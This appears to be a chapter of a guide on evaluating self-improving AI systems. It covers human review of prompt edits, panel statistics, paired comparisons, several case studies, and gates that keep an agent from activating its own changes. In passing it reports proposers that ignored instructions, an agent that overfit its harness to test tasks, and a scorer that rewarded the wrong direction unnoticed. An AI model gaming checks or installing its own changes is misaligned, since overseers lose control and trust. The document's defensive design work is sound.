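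The planted edits have to resemble the ones that worry the company. Any attentive reviewer would catch an instruction to insult customers. An edit that makes the agent write a polite, well-organised reply but leave out the refund deadline would be a better test. Including some known-good edits also helps, so that nobody can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The company also needs a fair number of planted bad edits. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

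### What a panel adds

Suppose three reviewers judge an edit separately, and each is right 75% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84.

So the panel is right 84% of the time if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but often they won't. Suppose one edit in five misleads all of them, perhaps because its replies look neat and the missing fact is easy to overlook. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time overall must then be right on about 94% of the other edits.

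| Number of reviewers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one edit in five misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 9 | 95% | 80% |

With shared errors, no panel can exceed 80% accuracy, however large it is. If reviewers are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the panel less accurate. In the worst condition of Wen and colleagues' experiment, people were right 41.5% of the time. If that rate applied to every question and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right only 37% of the time.

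Averaging scores has similar benefits and limits. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k−1)r).

For the psychiatrists, r was 0.269 across all qualities combined, which gives 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings, better but still only fair. Averaging also hides their disagreement about boundaries without resolving it, as it did earlier with the new and regular customers.

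Averaging ratings from a larger panel can raise reliability further. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts rate each simulated counselling conversation. On four of five scales, reliability was 0.20–0.26 for a single expert and 0.79–0.84 for the panel average. The paper calls the averages descriptive because different experts rated different conversations. Calculating the reliability of a panel that size from the single-expert figures gives somewhat lower values, about 0.67–0.78. On the fifth scale, averaging raised reliability from 0.03 to only 0.30. The simulated clients offered so little resistance that the experts had few chances to see how the counsellor handled it. Likewise, a panel can't judge how the support assistant treats angry customers if every customer in the sample is polite.

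Reviewers should give their verdicts before they talk to each other. Otherwise they may all adopt the first confident opinion, and three reviewers will then provide little more evidence than one.

### When a human verdict is too weak to decide

Acting on a human reviewer's verdicts, like acting on an automated judge's, must do more good than harm on average. If a reviewer is right about 75% of good edits and 75% of bad ones, like the LLM judge in the earlier table of 100 changes, and only one proposal in ten is good, then 25% of the edits she accepts will be good. If edits instead need a majority of three such reviewers, judging independently, 38% of accepted edits will be good. If all three must accept, the share rises to 75%, but the panel rejects 58% of the good edits. If a bad edit does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the edits accepted by all three will do as much harm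 as good on average.

When reviewers share errors, as in the last column of the table, unanimous approval is much weaker evidence that an edit is good. All the reviewers would approve the same 18 of the 90 bad edits, and only about 27% of the accepted edits would be good.

A narrow split is also weak evidence. If ten people chose between two replies by tossing coins, they would split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. Other warning signs are a reviewer who misses many of the planted edits and a preference that disappears when both replies have the same layout.

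The company's next step depends on the cause. If the reviewers differ at random, more comparisons will help. If they lack time or information, giving them an hour with the customer's records makes more sense than hiring three more people to skim the same replies. If they want different things, a manager has to choose between those aims, as with the dispute over tone. If they all share a bias, the company needs evidence from elsewhere, such as calls to customers or a small live test.

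When the extra evidence would cost more than the edit could be worth, the company should decline the edit and record the verdict as undecided, so that somebody can reopen the question if better evidence turns up.

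## Improvement loops built around human verdicts

A company that needs people to judge its changes has to learn as much as it can from a small number of human verdicts. Researchers have worked on this problem since 1986, when the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching, insect-like figures and let the user choose which would breed.

### A person in place of the score

Evolutionary computation imitates natural selection. A program generates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a formula called the fitness function, then combines and mutates the best ones to make the next generation. In interactive evolutionary computation, a person judges the designs instead of a formula. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveyed about 250 papers on the method. People had used it to design images, tunes, cars and suspension bridges. SBART, a drawing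 program, showed 20 pictures per generation. The user picked the ones she liked, and the program bred 20 more from them.

Engineers also used the method to adjust hearing aids. Only the wearer knows how a setting sounds, so no specialist can judge it for her. In the systems Takagi describes, the wearer rated what she heard and the program searched for better settings. Users preferred the results to those of a conventional fitting method.

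The main limit on these loops is human fatigue. According to Takagi, people can manage 10 or 20 generations at most. Screen size limits how many pictures they can compare at once, and memory limits how many sounds. An SBART user who lasted 20 generations would have seen 400 pictures, while Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and could have continued.

People's ratings also vary from one moment to the next, but this mattered less, because the search still converged in simulations. It only has to find a region of good designs, since designs that the user can't tell apart are equally good for her. A consistent bias, such as the preference for bold text described earlier, would still pull the search in one direction.

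Researchers found several ways to get more from each verdict. GenJam, which improvises jazz, let listeners rate phrases by pressing a "good" or "bad" button while the music played. A face-drawing program predicted how the user would rate unseen faces, based on their similarity to faces the user had already rated. A program that learned to classify flaws in stainless steel searched automatically and consulted a person only once every 100 generations. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) restricted the search to one kind of image, such as shoes, in the hope that users would need to explore less. An improvement loop that uses an LLM judge to decide which edits a person sees works roughly like the face-drawing program.

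### Comparing two versions at a time

Choosing the better of two candidates is often easier than rating each one. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) proposed an evolutionary search based on such choices but did not test it on real users.

If there are more than two candidates, somebody has to decide which pairs to compare. Mathematicians call this the duelling bandits problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and must divide her plays between learning the odds and using what she has learned. In the standard duelling version, which *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) sets out, the learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018)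 surveys methods for when no numerical reward is available.

The Bradley–Terry model turns these wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each version i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Suppose reviewers prefer draft B to the old prompt A in 60% of comparisons, and draft C to B in 60%. Then B is 1.5 times as strong as A, and C is 1.5 times as strong as B, so C is 2.25 times as strong as A. The model predicts that C would beat A in 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared the two directly.

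This prediction can fail when reviewers want different things. Suppose one reviewer ranks the versions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No version is best, and with equal numbers of comparisons the model would rate all three as equally strong.

A common rule for choosing the next pair relies on optimistic estimates. For each version i and rival j, the program calculates

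Uᵢⱼ = (share of comparisons that i has won against j) + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the two have met, t is the number of comparisons so far among all versions, and α is a constant slightly above one half. The program takes as leader a version whose estimate is at least 50% against every rival, so that it could still be the best. It then pairs the leader with the rival that has the highest estimate against it.

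Suppose A leads after 20 comparisons. B has beaten A in 6 of 16, and C has beaten A in 1 of 4. With α = 0.51, the estimate is 0.68 for B and 0.87 for C, so the reviewer compares A with C next. C has the worse record, but four comparisons are too few to rule it out.

Much of the theory is about minimising regret, which *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) defines for the ordinary bandit problem as the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Regret matters if live customers receive the losing replies. If reviewers read stored conversations instead, the company cares mainly about how many comparisons it has to pay for.

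### How many pairs a verdict takes

Suppose a reviewer compares 20 pairs of replies, each with one from the old prompt and one from the new, without knowing which is which. If the prompts were equally good, she would still prefer the same prompt in 15 or more pairs about 4% of the time. A result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only if one prompt wins at least 15 pairs.

But 20 pairs are enough only for large differences. If she would prefer the new prompt 60% of the time in the long run, she has only a 13% chance of reaching 15 wins. The method used earlier for the A/B test also gives the number of pairs she needs for an 80% chance. The share of wins in n pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√n if the prompts are equal and 0.49/√n if the true preference is 60%, so n has to satisfy

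0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.49/√n.

This gives n = 194. At three minutes a pair, she would need almost ten hours.

| True preference for the new version | Pairs needed | Time at three minutes a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 39 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 10 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 2.4 hours |

That is still much quicker than the live test of resolution rates, which needed 19,200 cases and more than three months. But the proposer can draft 50 edits in a night, and fully comparing each one with the old prompt would take 485 hours. Comparing only 20 pairs per edit would be faster, but it could make a useless edit look good by chance. If 20 edits were all useless, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them won at least 15 of its 20 comparisons.

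So the company should filter the candidates automatically first and send only a few to people. A program can reject any edit that drops refund deadlines or breaks an existing test, and an LLM judge can discard the edits that look clearly worse. Two finalists then need 388 pairs, or about 19 hours of reviewing. The filter should be fairly lenient, because nobody will see the good edits it throws away.

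Reviewers also make better use of their time if they skip pairs whose replies are practically identical. If an edit changes only one reply in five, most randomly chosen pairs contain nothing to judge. When reviewers skip those pairs, the result applies only to the fifth of conversations that changed, so a 60% preference among them overstates the improvement across all conversations.

### AskALCF: changes tested against expert labels

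The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility runs supercomputers and has an AI assistant that answers its users' questions. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that improves how the facility diagnoses the assistant's bad answers. For each answer, a list of 28 rules identifies which component was at fault, so that the right team can fix it. The central rules check whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question and, if not, whether the facility's documents contained it anywhere. If they did, the search failed; otherwise, somebody needs to write a page. An LLM judge then searches the documents itself and checks the diagnosis, but it can overrule only diagnoses that came from seven kinds of rule.

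Before the team made any changes, three scientists labelled answers from 150 real sessions with the correct diagnosis and their reasons, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team froze the resulting reference set of 150 labelled answers. They used 98 to design changes and held back 52 for evaluation, keeping answers from the same session together so that no conversation appeared in both sets.

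A person then studies a recurring error and proposes one limited change to the rules, the judge's instructions or the judge's power to overrule. Before running it, they name the target answers that should improve and the control answers that should stay the same. The possible decisions are to ship the change, revert it or decline it.

The team tested 12 changes and accepted 3:

| Version of the pipeline | Correct on design set (98) | Correct on held-out set (52) | Total (150) |
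|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| Judge may overrule certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better tests of whether the passages were sufficient | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules about clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

Most of the rejected changes were meant to alter the judge's conclusions without giving it new evidence, while the accepted ones changed how the pipeline interpreted or combined the evidence it already had.

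The gain from 35 to 40 correct answers out of 52 held-out ones is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement. Even if five diagnoses became correct and none became wrong, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If any became wrong, the evidence is weaker. The 95% interval for the final score of 77% runs from about 64% to 86%. Jiang and colleagues say they did not use these 52 answers to select changes, but they report reverting one revision because agreement on the evaluation set fell from 72% to 66%.

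The reference has weaknesses too. Only one expert labelled about two thirds of its answers, so we don't know whether another expert would have agreed. The experts also saw the judge's assessment while labelling. If that influenced their labels, the reference would favour the judge, which could inflate the largest gain, since that gain came from giving the judge more power.

### What the null edits revealed

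Jiang and colleagues also edited a prompt without changing its meaning and ran the edited version twice. The edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses the first time and 11 the second, and only two changed both times. If ten diagnoses each had an even chance of becoming right or wrong, the total score would typically move up or down by about three answers. The second and third accepted changes each gained three answers, so the totals alone can't show that either one worked.

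This is why naming the target answers in advance is useful. Under the null edit, each diagnosis changed about 6% of the time. If someone names three answers and all three change as predicted, independent noise would produce that result only about twice in 10,000 tries. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because people choose targets from among the pipeline's errors, and some of those errors would have disappeared on a second run without any edit.

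In a separate experiment, the team tried to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary clarifying questions. They replayed 288 real questions twice with the old prompt and once with a new one, using two models.

| | Old prompt | Old prompt, run again | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: failed to ask when it should have | 3 | 4 | 9 |
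| GPT-5.6: asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6: failed to ask when it should have | 15 | 17 | 24 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would show Claude asking 44 fewer questions. But 17 of those also disappeared when the team reran the old prompt, which leaves 27 attributable to the new one. The new prompt also made both models more likely to answer when they should have asked for details. Rerunning the old prompt can't show whether fewer questions are worth that drawback, so someone has to decide.

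None of these changes had reached the facility's users. The three accepted changes affected only the diagnosis of past answers. The new prompt had only been tested offline, and no documentation change had yet passed its owners' review and entered the live collection. AskALCF therefore shows how to test proposed changes carefully, but not whether the loop helps users.

### Where to put the people

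People in these systems do several different jobs, and the cost of each grows differently as the number of changes increases.

| Job | Human work for each new change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reference | None, while the labels remain valid | A wrong label affects every later verdict |
| Diagnosing failures | Reading some conversations | The reader may guess the cause wrongly |
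| Choosing between candidates | A new set of comparisons | Fatigue, or too few pairs |
| Auditing a judge | Checking a sample of its verdicts | Errors outside the sample |

Writing a reference takes the least time in the long run. The AskALCF team used the same 150 labels for all 12 proposals. If each label took ten minutes, the whole set took 25 hours, while comparing 194 pairs for each proposal would have taken 116 hours.

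AskALCF could reuse its labels because the correct diagnosis of an old answer stays the same when the pipeline changes. Labels for tone can't be reused this way, because a new prompt produces new replies that nobody has labelled. The support company can reuse a label such as "this customer needs to know the refund deadline", but it needs fresh verdicts on whether a new reply sounds kind.

During diagnosis, people can notice problems that nobody had thought to measure. Verheyden (2026), in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop*, recommends regularly reading a sample of conversations yourself, because the conversations an automated monitor flags will show only the problems it was designed to detect. Verheyden's employer, Langfuse, sells software for recording and reviewing conversations, but the advice makes sense anyway.

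Disagreements between two automated evaluators are a good place to start an audit. AskALCF's rules and its judge disagreed on 354 of 2,169 answers, or 16%. On the 98 design answers, the judge alone was right ten times and the rules alone seven times, so neither could replace the other. The judge's stated confidence was less useful for deciding when to trust it, because it was often highest when the judge and the rules already agreed. A few of the answers they agreed on are worth checking too, since both evaluators can make the same mistake.

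### Judges fitted to labels and then frozen

A company can also use its labels to build a judge for replies that nobody has seen yet. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a request. The judge was a program that combined ordinary code with a call to a language model. A coding model rewrote it over 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to the true rewards on 500 clothing tasks. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of edits to the shopping agent's program, on tasks involving other products and without access to the true rewards.

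Starting from a basic agent, this loop reached an average reward of 0.78 over five runs, compared with 0.70 for a loop guided by a judge with a fixed, hand-written rubric. On new tasks, the five-run averages were 0.79 and 0.70. The difference was smaller and less certain when the agent had already trained on clothing.

Fitting can stop a judge from penalising an agent for something it did right. In one example, a shopper asked for a rug, and the agent bought one that matched the request except for its size. The true reward was 0.83. The rubric judge penalised the wrong size but also the price, which was within budget, and gave 0.32. The fitted judge penalised only the size and gave 0.83.

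Better feedback during the search mattered more than a better choice at the end. Picking the best program from each run of the rubric-guided loop would have raised its average only from 0.697 to 0.705. The rest of the fitted judge's advantage came from the programs that its scores and comments helped to produce. A judge fitted to human labels could therefore improve or worsen many drafts that no person reads.

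But WebShop's labels come from a fixed scoring rule, not from people. Teng and colleagues found that the fitted judge's code predicted rewards just as well without the language model, which suggests the code approximated that rule well. There may be no such rule for tone. If experienced support agents disagree about it, a judge fitted to their labels will at best learn the majority's view.

The company needs fresh human labels when its standards change, for example if it decides that apologies should be shorter. Teng and colleagues did not test their method on changed criteria, or on outcomes that depend on information the judge can't see. The company also needs fresh labels for new kinds of conversation. The fitted judge's average error was 0.12 on clothing tasks but 0.17 to 0.18 on other products, although it still picked the best of the final candidates.

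A judge also needs new labels after its own verdicts have shaped the agent. The fitted judge's error was 0.168 on programs from the rubric-guided loop and 0.184 on programs from its own loop, while the rubric judge was about equally accurate on both. The difference is small and might have another explanation, but we would expect it if the loop had begun to favour programs that the fitted judge scores wrongly. The decision procedure's fifth step checks for this, and the experts' verdicts from that step can serve as new labels.

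### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer needs more information than the proposed edit itself. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated loop that produces much of this information. For every edit to a coding agent's harness, the proposer has to record which failures prompted the edit, their suspected cause, how the edit addresses that cause, which tasks should start passing and which might break. The loop checks these predictions in the next round and can undo edits that didn't work, one file at a time.

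Over ten rounds, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The loop optimised and scored the agent on the same 89 tasks, and the final figure is from the best round, so some of that gain may be luck. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search did not use, the agent solved 75.6% of the tasks with the new harness and 75.2% with the original, a difference of two tasks in 500. But the new harness also raised the scores of models from three other companies on the original 89 tasks, by 5 to 10 points.

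The predictions were much better for improvements than for damage:

| | Share of predictions that came true | Same, random guessing | Share of actual changes predicted | Same, random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that started passing | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that broke | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The loop's predictions of fixes were more accurate than guessing, and Lin and colleagues call them reliable, but two out of three predicted fixes did not happen. The proposer also did not predict about eight of every nine tasks that broke. A reviewer who checks only the risks that the proposer mentions will therefore miss most of the tasks that break.

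For the support assistant's short-answer edit, a reviewer could receive the evidence in this order:

1. Paired outputs. She compares replies from the old and new prompts without knowing which is which, and records her verdicts.
2. Cases that got worse. A program collects the conversations in which the new version failed a check that the old one passed, such as stating the refund deadline. The reviewer also reads a few conversations chosen at random.
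3. The diff. This is the exact text that the edit adds or removes, along with any other changes since the last review.
4. The failures. She reads some of the conversations that led to the edit and decides whether the proposer's explanation fits them.
5. The prediction. She sees what the proposer expected to improve or get worse, next to what happened and how far the scores moved under a null edit.

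The blind comparison has to come first because the diff would reveal which replies are new, and a persuasive explanation might change how she reads them.

The diff is still worth reading when the scores are good. Trivedy's *Better Harness* describes a similar loop at the software company LangChain, where people review changes after the automated tests. The reviewers often find instructions that fit only the test cases, which do no measurable harm but make every prompt longer. LangChain's tests were small, with as few as six held-out cases in a category, so the scores alone couldn't have been strong evidence that a change helped.

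Reviewers also need to see other recent changes because edits can interfere with each other. Lin and colleagues added each part of their evolved harness separately to the original one. The separate gains from the new memory, tools and control code added up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. The new system prompt made the original agent worse when added on its own. If the support company has approved several edits one by one, it should also compare the combined result with the version before the first edit.

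### Whether to automate the whole loop

Liu, in a post also called *Agentic Harness Engineering*, uses the same project to argue for less human guidance, because people have little attention to spare and models change too quickly for anyone to retune every harness by hand. At one stage the team told the proposer which parts of the harness to favor when editing. The proposer put 78% of its edits into one part, and the score stopped improving at 75.3%. After the team removed that advice and ran each task twice to give the proposer better evidence, the score reached 77.0%.

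The difference is about one and a half tasks out of 89, and the team changed several things at once, so this is weak evidence that the advice caused it. The result also comes from a setting where people told a proposer how to edit and scripted tests determined the verdict, so it doesn't show that people are unnecessary when no such tests exist.

In an earlier stage of the project, by contrast, the loop used only 30 tasks, and the proposer filled the harness with tricks for particular tasks, including a shortcut for computing Fibonacci numbers. The team discovered this by examining the edits. Liu concludes that people should focus on giving good, broad feedback and leave the method to the agent.

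Verheyden argues against full automation and proposes a similar division of labour. Agents can now carry out every step, but if they also maintain the tests, they optimise for a standard that is incomplete and slowly goes out of date. Verheyden would let them run experiments by default while people keep reading conversations and checking a sample of the grades. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an agent tests its own proposals in isolation and passes only the risky ones to people.

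For the support company, the strongest reason to automate is the time reviewing takes. If 50 drafts a night each needed a ten-hour comparison, people would soon stop reading carefully, as the developers and Claude Code testers in earlier studies seem to have done. The strongest reason not to automate everything is that people's verdicts are the only basis for trusting the company's judge of tone, and those verdicts go out of date. None of these projects ran the same loop with and without human verdicts, so how much the verdicts help is still unknown. The company could find out by having the automated loop choose one finalist and its human reviewers choose another, then comparing both with the current version in one of its few live tests.

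## Keeping the proposal of a change apart from its activation

Suppose the company's reviewers have compared the two prompts and prefer the one that asks for short answers. The edit is still a draft. Before it reaches a customer, someone could alter the text the reviewers approved, a colleague could change the live prompt, or the program that wrote the edit could install it without waiting for anyone. The company can guard against all three by dividing the work among people and programs that can each write to only one place.

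### From draft to live

The live prompt is version 41. The proposer can read it but not change it, so it saves its draft in a separate folder. An evaluation program runs the automated tests and attaches the results and the reviewers' blind comparisons. The draft then waits in a queue until a named person approves it, rejects it or marks it undecided. If she approves it, a separate release program installs it as version 42, at first for one new conversation in ten. After looking at the results, a release manager either extends version 42 to everyone or has the program restore version 41.

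| Step | Who acts | What they can write |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated draft | Proposer | Files in its own folder |
| Recorded evidence | Evaluation program | Results attached to that draft |
| Pending queue | Queue program | The draft's status |
| Decision | Named reviewer | An approval, a rejection or "undecided" |
| Activation | Release program | The live version, if a valid approval exists |
| Limited exposure | Release program | The share of conversations that use the new version |
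| Full release or rollback | Release manager | An instruction to the release program |

Taking away the proposer's write access works even if the proposer ignores its instructions, as Pan's harness experiments (described earlier) show it may. The support company's proposer also reads thousands of customer messages, any of which might contain text that it mistakes for an instruction. If it can't write to the live prompt, the worst it can do is save a bad draft.

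Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives its customers similar advice. Its *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends testing changes offline and releasing them gradually, and warns against agents that modify themselves while running. Feedback from live use is noisy, and a bad automatic update reaches every copy of the agent at once.

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sets out much the same sequence for robots. Each proposed revision to a robot's harness comes with a note that names the component it affects, the past missions that prompted it, the intended effect and the version to return to if it fails. The revision must keep the safety rules intact, cause no losses on a fixed set of checks, improve a measure named in advance, and receive authorisation for release. Naming the measure beforehand serves the same purpose as AskALCF's rule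 of listing the target answers before a test.

An approved revision takes effect only between missions, so a robot finishes each mission with the configuration it started with. The support company can do the same with conversations. A customer who starts a conversation under version 41 should finish it under version 41. Otherwise, the assistant's manner may change halfway through, and nobody will know which version caused a complaint. The robot missions that Wang and colleagues document show navigation and inspection, so they are better evidence for the harness than for the process of revising it.

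### Approval of one exact text

The draft and the live prompt can both change while a proposal waits for approval. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe an agent that has to deal with this regularly. AllPath trades shares with simulated money at real market prices, and each night it reviews its day and proposes revisions to its own trading strategies. A strategy is a file with four parts: the reason for holding a share, the rules for buying and selling it, an authorisation level that determines which trades need a person's consent, and a status that determines whether the system monitors the strategy. A revision goes live only if it passes three checks:

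1. The live file is identical, byte for byte, to the one from which the agent worked out the revision.
2. The new version number is higher than the current one.
3. The revision changes only the reason and the rules.

The first check matters when the live prompt changes after a draft is written. Suppose the proposer drafts the short-answer edit on Tuesday from version 41. On Wednesday a colleague edits the live prompt, adding a line that tells the assistant to state refund deadlines. On Thursday the reviewer approves Tuesday's draft. Because the draft is a full copy of the prompt, installing it would delete the colleague's line, even though nobody had decided to remove it. Under AllPath's rule, the release program would detect that the live prompt had changed, install nothing and return the draft to the queue.

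AllPath's developers nearly released it with this fault. A review before launch found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer one that had tightened a stop-loss, the price at which the agent sells to limit a loss.

After such a mismatch, the company should combine the two edits and test the result, because nobody has evaluated them together. Similarly, if the live files have changed since a change to an agent's skills was evaluated, OpenClaw, a personal AI agent program, requires a new evaluation before the change can go live. AllPath also recalculates the differences each time a person opens a proposal, so she sees what her approval would do now. It warns her if the live file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal.

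Version numbers that only increase never repeat, and they keep the history in order. If two different prompts had the number 42, an engineer investigating a customer's complaint couldn't tell which one the agent had been using.

The approval must also apply only to the text the reviewer read. Otherwise the proposer could revise the draft after the reviewer's decision, and her approval would carry over to sentences she had never seen. A common solution is to store a fingerprint of the text with the approval. This is a short code calculated from the text, and in practice it changes if even one character does. The release program recalculates the fingerprint before installing anything and stops if it doesn't match the stored one.

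When AllPath's chat agent drafts a newer revision of a strategy, the system marks the older chat draft as superseded and cancels its approval link. Each link works once and expires after 24 hours. The review before launch also found that two processes could act on the same order at the same time and execute it twice. The fix is to mark an approval as used in the same indivisible step that acts on it.

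These checks keep the files consistent but cannot determine whether a revision is a good idea. They rejected no proposals in nearly eight weeks of operation.

### Permissions and acceptance rules

AllPath's third check prevents a revision from expanding the agent's powers. The agent can propose a tighter stop-loss, but it cannot switch off a strategy's monitoring or give itself permission to trade without asking. Engineers call the parts of a file that the agent cannot change "frozen fields". For the support assistant, the prompt's wording could be open to proposals, while the largest refund it may issue alone and the switch that takes it offline would be frozen.

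Freezing a field is not enough if a change to ordinary text can have the same effect as changing the field. Suppose the refund limit is frozen at $50 and a new line in the prompt tells the assistant to split larger refunds into several small ones. The assistant can then refund more than $50 on an order without any change to the frozen number. The refund tool should therefore enforce the limit itself, by adding up everything it has paid on an order.

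The rules for accepting a change need at least as much protection, because a proposer that can edit them can approve its own changes. *Infinity Machine* divides its research agent into a "genome" and a "kernel". The agent may propose changes to the genome, which contains prompts, tools, skills and stored lessons, but it cannot write to the kernel, which contains the scorers, the private test data, the version history and the gate. Before scoring a proposed edit, the kernel checks that the edit touches only the genome and no more than 12 files, and that the kernel's own files are unchanged byte for byte.

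Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, goes further by restricting what a proposal can express. The part of the system that revises the agent's safety policy writes its proposals in a format that can express only policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a blocked category of action, so it cannot propose changes to the tests or to the program that judges proposals. Soni also requires the acceptance test for each new feature to be written before the feature, so that nobody can adjust the test to suit the result.

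Such protections can contain mistakes too, so Soni tests them by breaking them deliberately. In one version of the system's model, an action can skip the required permission, and the checking program finds the fault in four steps. The full check covers a simplified model with 291 possible states and leaves out the learned parts of the system. Soni also acknowledges grading the system with its own tests. But the technique is easy to copy. The support company could submit a draft that raises the refund limit, an approval for last week's text, and a used approval link, then check that the release program refuses all three.

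Some working systems leave gaps in this protection. At the software company Salesforce, an automated loop edits the instructions of a program that writes skills for AI agents. According to Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop*, a person must approve changes to the main skills directory, but changes to evaluation datasets and bot settings can go live once they pass automated tests and a bot's review. The company classes these files as low-risk because an error in them breaks nothing immediately, but a wrong entry in an evaluation dataset affects every later verdict that relies on it.

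*Infinity Machine* normally requires a person to approve a scorer that an agent has written. In its fully autonomous mode, three machine checks replace the person: the kernel tries the scorer on cases with known answers, another agent tries to cheat it, and a third agent, which never sees the scorer, checks the final result. In one of the three autonomous runs, the scorer rewarded movement in the wrong direction, and none of these checks caught the error. A person might have missed it too, but reading a new scorer once takes much less time than reviewing every change it will later approve.

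### No answer means no

A review queue needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer doesn't reply. If the company lets drafts go live after 48 hours without an objection, they can go live unreviewed while the reviewer is on holiday, and the proposer can get almost anything through by submitting more drafts than the reviewer can read. In AllPath, an unused approval link expires.

Wang and colleagues' robot harness never treats a missing check as a success. If a camera image is too old or unclear to confirm that the robot has done a task, the harness keeps the task marked as unfinished. OpenClaw's rule for changes to skills is more permissive, because an evaluator can block a change only if it finishes its work and decides to block it. If the evaluator crashes, OpenClaw records the failure, but the change can still go ahead. This avoids delays when a test server is down, but a broken evaluator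 then has the same practical effect as one that approves everything.

The loop that proposes changes can also go wrong when reviewers stay silent. The Salesforce loop looks for comments that human reviewers keep making about new skills, then edits the program's instructions to prevent the problem. When the comments become rarer, it makes fewer changes, and Sechdeva takes this as a sign of better skills. The loop changed something only twice in its first six cycles. The skills may well have improved, but the record would look the same if reviewers had stopped reading closely. Sechdeva warns that the method fails where people approve work without looking at it. Planting a few faulty skills among the real ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

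### Staging an agent's memory

Prompt changes are fairly easy to hold for review, because the assistant doesn't need to edit its own prompt to answer a customer. Memory changes are harder to hold, since agents often write to memory while they work. If the assistant stores the note "refunds take ten days" after one unusually slow case, it may give every later customer the wrong estimate.

Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature in research preview, describes a way to make larger revisions to an agent's memory without modifying the original. A "dream" is a job that reads the memory and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised copy with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. A developer can read the copy and then either delete it or attach it to future sessions with a separate request. If the job fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished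 copy remains, so a release program should check that the job completed before attaching the copy.

Staging makes review possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can either review the changes or let the feature update memory automatically. The small notes an agent makes during a session also go straight into its memory. For the support assistant, the company could keep such notes within one customer's account until a person approves them for general use.

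OpenClaw separates proposal from activation for skills but not for memory. Its *Skill Workshop* stores a new or revised skill as a proposal, and only the "apply" command can make it live. Its background revision of memory changes the live file directly. It first saves the previous version, then lists what it added, merged or replaced. A person can reverse the change later, but by then the agent may have acted on it.

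A single setting can remove the human decision. One edition of OpenClaw's *skill workshop* documentation describes an approval prompt that appears by default when an agent tries to apply a proposal. *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide to a release from October 2026, describes the opposite default, which lets the agent apply its own proposals without asking. A company that relies on the prompt should check the setting after every upgrade and keep it where the agent can't change it.

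### Which changes can skip the human decision

Requiring a person for every spelling correction would waste the reviewers' attention. Wang and Qi propose two conditions that a change must meet to go live without human sign-off. Let g be 0 if the company can undo the change by putting back a stored copy, and 1 if somebody would have to construct an undo and get it approved. Let σ be the measured strength of the verifier, and σ_min the lowest strength that the company will accept, given the cost of a wrong approval. The rule is

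g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min.

If nobody has measured one of the two, the change needs a person.

A strong verifier and an easy way to undo changes are both necessary. Even a strong verifier sometimes approves a bad change, and without a stored copy of the previous version, the damage could be permanent. Any replacement would also have to pass the same evaluator that approved the mistake. If changes are easy to undo but the verifier is worthless, the loop will keep swapping one version for another without improving anything.

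On Wang and Qi's platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can go live automatically if the verifier for those edits is strong enough. A person has to approve updates to a model's weights, even though the platform keeps the previous version, because those updates depend on the kind of judge that can fail without giving an error. The short-answer edit is in the same position, because the company has version 41 in storage but no reliable automated judge of tone.

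Wang and Qi tested the value of a stored copy on the airline tasks described earlier. They changed the agent's prompt, undid the change, and counted how many tasks had the same outcome as with the original agent. They also tested a null change by comparing the original agent with itself.

| How they undid the change | Tasks with the original outcome | Original agent compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
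| Put back the stored prompt | 95% | 95% |
| Had a model write an undo, first version | 75% | 98% |
| Second version | 83% | 98% |
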